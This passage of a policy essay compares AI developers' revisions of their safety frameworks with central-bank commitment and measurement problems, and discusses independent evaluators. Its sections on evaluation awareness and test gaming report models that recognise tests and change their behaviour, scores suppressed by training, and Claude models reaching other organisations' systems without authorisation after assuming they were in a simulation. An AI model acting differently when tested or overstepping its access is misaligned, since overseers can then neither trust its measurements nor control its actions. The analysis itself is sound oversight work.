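5. People foresee all this, so they do not believe the promise and its value never arrives.

The first four fit an AI developer fairly well. People did act on Anthropic's framework. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus to the mast. Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions because of the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the post and led the 2026 rewrite of the policy at Anthropic, thought there was probably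 some truth in these complaints but had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

A harsh rule can distort the estimate it depends on, even before anyone rewrites the rule. Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that declaring a model past one of the next thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the old policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

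Developers can also revise their own frameworks. METR found provisions for updates in all twelve frameworks it reviewed, and conditions for halting development in eight. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The fifth premise holds only in part. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who had never trusted the policy. But Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted a substantial chance that its commitments would one day force a pause. In Kydland and Prescott's argument nobody is fooled, so the promise is merely useless. If some people believe the promise, the company benefits from it and those who relied on it bear the loss.

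An invented example shows how a developer could get into this position. A company promises to pause if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready, and it puts the chance of that at 20 percent. The promise immediately brings recruits and goodwill worth 10 units. A pause would lose the company 30 units of business and prevent harm that it values at 20, so pausing would leave it 10 units worse off. When it makes the promise, it expects to gain 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 8 units. If a model then crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company already has the recruits and goodwill, so it does better by breaking the promise unless that would damage it by more than 10 units. A fine of 15 units would be enough to change its decision.

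The company in this example learns nothing about AI between making its promise and breaking it. A developer that discovers it set its threshold in the wrong place has a better reason to change its policy, although the two cases can look the same to outsiders.

### The case against binding oneself early

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's mistake was to make commitments that people took as binding before anyone knew enough to choose them well. He thinks the old policy partly succeeded, because it helped Anthropic build good filters against weapons requests. The filters needed work from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts Anthropic would have built them to the same standard without a declared goal. But he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

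People generally understood the policy's next level to require security against state-backed attackers, possibly within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect. Anthropic could bet on long shots, or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky argues that people get more done when a goal is difficult but achievable, much as he runs a faster 5K when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for the world record.

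An achievable goal can still be the wrong one. Anthropic put a lot of work into limiting how much data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from ordinary security.

How sure a company should be of a rule before binding itself depends on the two ways of going wrong. Let B be the loss if a company that is free to choose abandons a good rule, E the loss if a bound company has to follow a bad one, and q the chance that the rule is bad. Binding is the better choice when

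(1 − q)B > qE, or q < B / (B + E)

If B is 30 and E is 10, the company should bind itself as long as the chance of a bad rule is below 75 percent. This assumes that an unbound company would always abandon a good rule. If it would keep the rule half the time, B falls to 15 and the limit to 60 percent. E is small for a filter but can be very large for a long pause at a badly understood threshold. A company that wrongly escapes such a pause can also do enormous harm, so the formula does not settle the hardest cases.

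One compromise is a promise that can be broken, but only with a penalty. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann showed that a government can benefit from a central banker whom it can overrule only by accepting a penalty, because it will then do so only in extreme situations. METR's original 2023 proposal for AI frameworks, which Karnofsky quotes, similarly let a company continue development if its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else. But the company had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own development was no longer safe.

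Central banks with inflation targets have a fixed goal but choose how to pursue it, an arrangement the economists Ben Bernanke and Frederic Mishkin called "constrained discretion". In Britain, the government sets the target, the Bank of England chooses the interest rate, and the governor must write a public letter if inflation is more than a percentage point off target. The Bank can revise its estimate of the output gap or replace its models without breaking a promise.

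By analogy, an AI framework would fix a limit on risk and leave the tests and safeguards to the developer. Anthropic moved in this direction in 2024, when it replaced some detailed lists of safeguards with the standard those safeguards had to meet. Its 2026 policy does roughly the opposite, since Anthropic still commits itself to particular measures, such as maintaining its existing filters, but the limit on risk has become a recommendation for the whole industry. Inflation targeting also lets the public check every month whether the bank is meeting its goal, an advantage that no AI framework can copy at present.

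### Anthropic's changes since 2023

The changelog in Anthropic's current policy makes it possible to apply the tests. These are the changes that matter most here:

| Date | Change | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Autonomous replication leads to more tests instead of stronger safeguards | Response |
| March 2025 | Separate thresholds for two levels of AI research ability, and a new one for help to state weapons programs | Threshold |
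| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Response |
| February 2026 | End of the pause commitment; stronger future safeguards become recommendations | Response |
| February 2026 | One threshold for AI research instead of two | Threshold |
| April and July 2026 | New wording for the AI research threshold | Threshold |

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic had made it a trigger for stronger safeguards, partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It later concluded that the level it had chosen did not require the ASL-3 safeguards, and turned the trigger into a "checkpoint" that leads to further tests and faster preparation. This example best supports Karnofsky's view, because a company unable to revise its policy would have had to keep a rule it no longer believed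 in. The same update loosened the policy by dropping the sixfold buffer, but also tightened it by adding a threshold for AI research.

In March 2025, Anthropic split one threshold into two, separating the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job from the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. Splitting a threshold loosens a policy only if some models now need weaker safeguards than before. In the same update, Anthropic withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

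The May 2025 change looks most like time inconsistency. On May 14 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop, and eight days later it activated ASL-3 for the first time. It explained that attackers were more likely to bypass the model's filters than to steal the model, and that few employees were capable of theft. That argument is sensible, but it would have applied equally well a year earlier. Karnofsky adds that stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available, which suggests that the deadline also mattered.

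In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Its main stated reason was that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and its difficulty in telling whether models had crossed thresholds. But Karnofsky denied that a recent discovery about regulation had prompted the change. He thought that waiting to make it until a pause was due would have sent other companies a worse signal than making it early and on principle.

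The research threshold moved at the same time. According to GovAI, the old policy required Anthropic, once a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, to make the case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new threshold applied only when AI could compress two years of progress into one. A model that replaced junior researchers without doubling the pace of progress would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

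The earlier promises always had an exception, which GovAI finds grew with each major version of Anthropic's policy. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could consider lowering its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Since 2026 the lower level has been its default, and it goes higher if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

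Researchers at GovAI first reacted negatively to Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, then became more favorable. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought openly changing the policy was better than keeping the promise and using the exception, because using the exception would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its own models added little risk. They also noted that the rewrite had not weakened any safeguard already in place. But they expected some companies to use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and pointed out that Anthropic would still largely evaluate its own work.

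Mowshowitz agreed that announcing the change in advance was better than quietly breaking the promise later. But he argued that Anthropic had benefited from letting people believe the promise, and that a good reason for breaking it did not excuse the company from the consequences. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held to account. These judgments are compatible, because even a justified change can give people reason to trust the next promise less.

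Later events are some evidence against the most cynical reading. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, though no incident had forced it to. The company also planned to wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. On the same day, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. So a company can slow down without a binding promise. But Anthropic alone decided when to stop and for how long, and it now has public shareholders who may be less patient.

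### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the April 2025 revision as focusing more sharply on the most important risks and strengthening the requirements for reducing them. The revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, though it had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk.

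The change was smaller than the labels suggest. OpenAI's old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before safeguards. A model could therefore be High under the new system and still have met the old limit. But the clause about rivals does change the response, because OpenAI could lower its safeguards after another company's release even if its own model and threshold stayed the same. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it announce the change publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause also depends on a release, which is public, whereas Anthropic's 2024 exception could apply when a rival was merely about to pass a threshold, which is much harder to check.

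The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new structure but criticized OpenAI for not specifying how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. This omission weakens the outsider's tests, because a company can lower its standard of proof without changing the written framework.

OpenAI announced the rewrite of its safety rules in August 2026, after Astra's approach to the Critical threshold and a security breach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach is a good reason to revise the rules for models still in development. But a developer also has the strongest motive to weaken its rules when a model is at the threshold. Once OpenAI publishes the new rules, outsiders can apply the 2025 rules to Astra and see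 whether the new ones permit anything that the old ones would have stopped.

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. In September 2025, it sharpened the definitions of its critical capability levels to single out the threats that need the strictest governance (Google DeepMind, 2025). Sharper definitions can also exclude models that the old ones covered, so the company should show how the change affects borderline cases.

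Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, version 3.1, made its framework stricter, so competition has not pushed every revision toward weaker rules. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, describes two main changes, the addition of the Tracked Capability Levels and a higher security standard for misuse risks. The new standard adds protection against insiders, whom Anthropic had partly excluded from its own standard a year earlier.

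### One central bank and several developers

When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, no rival central bank takes over its borrowers. Its commitment problem is mainly with the public. An AI developer has that problem too, but its competitors can also gain from its restraint.

Suppose two developers have models past a threshold and neither has adequate safeguards. The careful developer's model adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and the careless one's adds 5. If both go ahead, the added risk is 7 points. If only the careful developer waits and nothing else changes, the added risk falls to 5 points.

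Anthropic argues that if the careful developer pauses, the careless one sets the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the chance to do safety research. If this raises the careless developer's contribution to the risk from 5 points to 8, pausing makes the world more dangerous. If it rises only to 6, pausing still helps. The argument for going ahead therefore works only if a pause would increase the risk from others by more than the careful developer's own contribution. Nobody has measured either quantity, and a company that wants to go ahead has an interest in the answer.

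One possible solution is for developers to make promises that depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic commits to match its competitors' safety, delaying development if necessary, when it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models have contained the catastrophic risk. Such promises could sustain restraint among a group of careful companies, but if each waits for proof about the others, none has to act first. Karnofsky doubts that all developers want mutual restraint. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity.

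Bank regulators are closer to the developers' position than central bankers are, because a country can attract banking business by demanding less capital. The Basel rules address this with common minimum standards and reciprocity. When a country raises its countercyclical buffer, regulators elsewhere must make their own banks hold the extra capital, up to 2.5 percent, against loans in that country. A government could similarly require the same safeguards for every model sold in its market, wherever the developer trained it. Developers would then lose no customers there by complying, but the law would not cover models that companies use only for their own research.

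Anthropic concludes in its policy that outside bodies should probably decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. GovAI thought that, by this logic, the company should have been pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed legislation with mandatory testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. A national law would limit competition among that country's developers but not competition between countries.

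## Who makes the estimate, and how the measured party can affect it

A law can require developers to test their models, but the developers would still run most of the tests, and they know that a high score on a dangerous ability brings expensive safeguards. The model can also affect the result if it recognizes a test and behaves differently. Since the 1970s, economists have studied people with an interest in a statistic, but they have had little reason to study cases where the thing being measured can tell that it is being measured.

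### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law applies when someone gains from changing an indicator and can do so without changing what it represents.

To hold down the money supply, the Bank of England repeatedly penalized banks between 1973 and 1980 if their interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by guaranteeing short-term IOUs that companies sold directly to investors. The company got its loan and the investor got a safe asset, but no deposit appeared in the statistics. When the scheme ended in June 1980, the business returned to the banks, and the main measure of the money supply jumped by about 5 percent in a month.

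The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, does not require anyone to game an indicator. People form their expectations under one policy, so an economist who has estimated how they behave cannot assume that they will behave the same way under another. Suppose that

inflation = expected inflation + 5 − unemployment rate

and that the central bank has always aimed for 2 percent inflation. People expect 2 percent, so the data show that inflation equals 7 minus the unemployment rate. A new governor concludes that accepting 3 percent inflation will cut unemployment from 5 percent to 4. This works until people expect 3 percent. Inflation then equals 8 minus the unemployment rate, and unemployment is back at 5 percent with higher inflation.

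A better measure of money would have solved much of the British problem. The governor's problem was that people's behavior had changed. Every figure was already accurate, so improving the statistics would not have helped.

### Training toward a test and away from it

Goodhart's law can distort capability tests in both directions. A developer benefits from a high score on a coding benchmark that customers read, and from a low score on a test of whether its model can help with biological weapons.

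Training can raise a model's test score more than it raises the ability the test is meant to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes this point about alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Companies publish the results, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game the tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on contamination and "Goodharting".

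Training that lowers a model's test score is harder to judge, because some of it is a real safeguard. Leaving virology papers out of the training data can lower the model's actual ability. Training the model to fail a particular set of virology questions may lower only the score, and someone who trains it further could recover the ability. Suppose a model scores 50 on the developer's usual questions, below a threshold of 60, but 65 on new questions of the same difficulty. The gap suggests that training lowered the model's score on the usual questions in particular, whether or not anybody intended it.

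Testers can look for such gaps if they keep some questions secret, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics does with the list of shops it surveys for its consumer price index. But a developer that runs the model on its own computers can record the questions as they arrive, so testers need a steady supply of new ones or a way to check that nobody trains on the old ones.

The Lucas critique matters most when a regulator estimates harm from capability. Suppose attackers have mostly used models that score above 60, and models that score 55 have played a part in only 4 attacks a year. A regulator concludes that 55 is fairly safe and requires strict filters from 60 upward. Attackers then switch to the unfiltered models, and attacks involving them rise from 4 to 15 a year, even though nobody manipulated the test scores. Data from before a safeguard can therefore lead a regulator to set the threshold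 too high. The numbers here are invented, and nobody has measured such a shift for AI, so the argument rests on the comparison with monetary policy.

### Models that recognize a test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test "evaluation awareness". It distorts a result only if the model also behaves differently. Let a be the share of test runs that the model recognizes, p its success rate when it does not recognize the test, and q its success rate when it does. Then

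measured success rate = (1 − a)p + aq

If a model recognizes 40 percent of its tests (a = 0.4), and succeeds 50 percent of the time when it suspects nothing (p = 0.5) but only 10 percent of the time when it recognizes a test (q = 0.1), the measured success rate is 34 percent, which is 16 points too low. Increasing the number of runs from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error from about 5 points to half a point, but the estimate is still 16 points too low. If the model succeeds equally often whether or not it recognizes a test (q = p), there is no distortion, even if it recognizes every test.

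Models seldom mention suspecting that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports that the model wrote about being in a test in about 11 of every 1,000 turns. Researchers who examined its internal activity found unspoken signs of recognition in another 65. A tester who read only the model's output would have missed about six in seven of the clear cases. The internal method missed some too, finding no clear sign in 8 of the 11 turns in which the model openly raised the possibility. In about 29 percent of transcripts, which each contain many turns, the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

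*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a different measure, which covers more recent models. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's recognition that it was being tested shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32 percent for Claude Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this recognition changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction.

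That objection is fair, since the distortion depends on the difference between p and q as well as on a. The figures also come from tests of how models behave, so they are only indirect evidence about tests of dangerous abilities. But if the same shares applied to tests of dangerous abilities, and q stayed at 10 percent, a rise in a from 32 to 43 percent could hide a rise in p from 50 to almost 58 percent, because the measured rate would be 37 percent for both models.

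Believing that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar quotes Anthropic's account of an incident in which Mythos 5 recognized that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, but "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Because a model that thinks it is being tested does not always look safer than it is, testers cannot correct for the effect by adding a fixed amount to its measured danger.

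In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe" and that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it thinks. The company therefore uses other evidence, including its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, to support its case that models have no severe hidden misalignment. It considers it "somewhat likely" that its defenses would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

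This is better than relying on behavioral tests alone. But the defenses include monitoring, and a model that can recognize a test may also be able to recognize when it is being monitored, which could weaken two parts of the argument at once.

Unlike an economic aggregate, an AI model may detect that it is being measured and change its behavior. This weakens several of the lessons from central banking, including the use of past revisions to set a safety margin. If newer models detect more tests, errors in estimates for older models will be a poor guide to the errors for newer ones. Adding a second indicator made estimates of the output gap more stable, but a second test helps much less if the model detects both.

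Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer precedent. Their software recognized the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. AI testers can compare test results with records of ordinary use, but those records would ideally contain very few uses of catastrophic abilities, which would leave little to compare.

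### Separating the estimate from the decision

In the United States, statisticians at the Commerce and Labor departments compile the figures for output, prices and unemployment. Economists on the Federal Reserve's staff use these figures to make forecasts and estimate the output gap. A committee then sets the interest rate, and its members can disagree with the staff. A member who wants lower rates can argue that the natural rate of unemployment has fallen, but cannot change last month's unemployment figure.

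Argentina shows what can happen without this separation. In 2007 its government began interfering with the national statistics institute. For years afterward, official inflation was around 10 percent, while private economists put it above 20. The government had issued bonds whose payments rose with official inflation, so a lower figure reduced what it owed. The International Monetary Fund censured the country over its data in 2013.

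Central bank independence is a separate protection, which means that ministers cannot order a change in the interest rate or easily dismiss the people who set it. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no visible loss of growth or employment. But a dislike of inflation may lead countries both to keep it low and to make their central banks independent. The economist Adam Posen argued that political opposition to inflation, especially from the financial industry, explained the pattern.

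Britain provides somewhat better evidence on cause and effect. When the government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, the inflation rate implied by bond prices fell within weeks. Investors evidently expected an independent bank to resist pressure to keep rates low.

None of this shows that independent officials make better estimates. The Federal Reserve had been formally independent of the Treasury since 1951, and it still relied on badly mistaken estimates of potential output in the 1970s. By analogy, having outsiders run capability tests instead of the developer would remove a motive for finding that a model is below a threshold, but it would not improve a weak test.

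An AI developer usually tests its own model, judges the results and decides what to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the frameworks often didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Most companies also scored zero on whether they had a dedicated executive risk officer, while Anthropic scored 75 percent.

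These scores measure what companies had written down, so a company could have better safeguards than its documents describe. They also depend partly on judgment. Still, if a framework does not specify who decides, outsiders cannot check whether that person was independent of the people who wanted to release the model.

### Records of past estimates

To study revisions, economists needed the old figures as well as separate offices, but government databases normally replaced old figures with new ones. The economists Croushore and Stark recovered the old figures for their collection of data vintages at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, largely from old government publications. Each column in their tables contains the data as they stood on one date, and each row shows how the figure for one quarter changed.

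The Federal Reserve releases its staff forecasts after about five years. A forecast from August 1970, for example, preserves the judgment of the people who wrote it, which economists could not have reconstructed later by rerunning an old formula on old data.

Some pieces of an AI archive already exist. METR (2026) revised its review of the research section in Anthropic's February risk report and published both versions with an appendix on the differences. Anthropic's August report raised the company's February assessment of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted. But these documents address different questions, so nobody can use them to calculate a typical revision.

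### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators gained much more access in 2026, though the terms varied by assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions.

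METR's study of AI research at Anthropic went deeper. According to Bot Mutiny, it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no payment. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and the redactions were heavy, but METR had the right to disclose them and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

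Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR would have employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company cannot veto the six evaluators' conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

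OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4. It went further in mid-November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

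Outside scrutiny can help a developer find incidents it missed, even before the evaluator reads anything. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

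*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Accounting rules would normally bar auditors who had lived with or dated the people they audited. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot end its supervision by canceling an agreement.

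Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority, since it cannot order Anthropic to add a safeguard or hold back a model. But METR did publish its view that the July models might already have crossed the company's threshold, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have described the acceleration more informatively than "less than two". An evaluator with no power over decisions can still improve the public record if it can publish what the company would prefer to leave out.

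Another difficulty is that the measured company may pay its evaluator. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would evaluate its models, and acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. These ties are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criterion that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate.

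An evaluation can be reliable even when the measured party pays for it. American national banks pay fees to the federal agency that examines them, under an arrangement set by law. But before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and an agency that was too strict could lose their business. This comparison suggests that the main danger is a company's freedom to choose and dismiss its evaluator.

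Governments could provide evaluators whom a developer cannot dismiss. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for voluntary government access to the top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare argued in October that the arrangement had become a licensing system in practice, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Since August 2, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. Neither arrangement has produced a public series of capability estimates.

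### What a public record would contain

A useful record would have an entry for every estimate that affected a decision, and nobody would be able to overwrite an old entry. This invented example uses a threshold of 100:

| Field | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version A, as released | Version A, as released |
| Date | March 3 | September 9 |
| Test version | Suite 2 | Suite 3 |
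| Elicitation | Basic tools, 10 million tokens | Better tools, 100 million tokens |
| Estimate | 88 | 96 |
| Error (95% range) | 80 to 96 | 90 to 102 |
| Decision | Release with ordinary safeguards | Add stronger filters |
| Revision | None yet | +8 |

The September testers should also run the old suite with the new tools. If the result is 93, better elicitation accounts for 5 points of the revision and the new suite for 3. Each entry should record who made the estimate and any signs that the model recognized the test.

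It should also list the safeguards that were actually running, because a record of what the policy required would not show whether any were off. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its biological weapons filters were off.

With enough entries, a company could calculate the typical size of a revision by squaring the revisions, averaging them and taking the square root. If the revisions are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, five of them are enough to estimate this figure to within about 32 percent, and 20 to within about 16 percent. One developer might need years to collect 20, so companies should use the same format and pool their records. They would also have to keep old models available to testers.

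### Secrecy and dangerous detail

Companies withhold evidence for two main reasons. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text when it thought the public benefit did not justify disclosure. According to METR, Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is partly a safety argument, because faster competitors would leave everyone less time to prepare.

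Most of the record, such as an estimate of 96 with an error of 6, would reveal little that could help a rival build a model. Forecasts of unreleased models are more sensitive, so their publication would have to wait. On the day of the decision, a company could give the full entry to an outside body or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anybody changed the text. Readers could then check that the forecast released a year later was the original.

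The record should leave out hazardous detail, including test questions, successful prompts and descriptions of the laboratory steps a model helped with. An attacker could still learn from a published estimate which model to try, so a developer that discovers a serious miss should be able to fix it before disclosing the revision. The delay should have a fixed maximum, and an outside evaluator should see the unredacted entry at once. Anthropic's pilot already had part of this arrangement, because METR and an internal review team received all the redacted text and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate.

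Cotra makes a stronger objection to relying on evaluators who see secret evidence. She argues that the science of measuring these risks is so immature that there are few settled claims to verify, and that standards cannot develop if outsiders have to trust opaque judgments. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A record of estimates would help researchers find out which methods prove reliable over time, but they would need the methods and some of the data to find out why.

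Companies may also fear that a revision will count against them. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, and an upward revision could look like an admission of a violation. Statisticians face a similar risk. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published large downward revisions to job growth. A law that requires a record should therefore penalize hiding or delaying a revision, but should not treat a revision as proof that the first estimate was dishonest.
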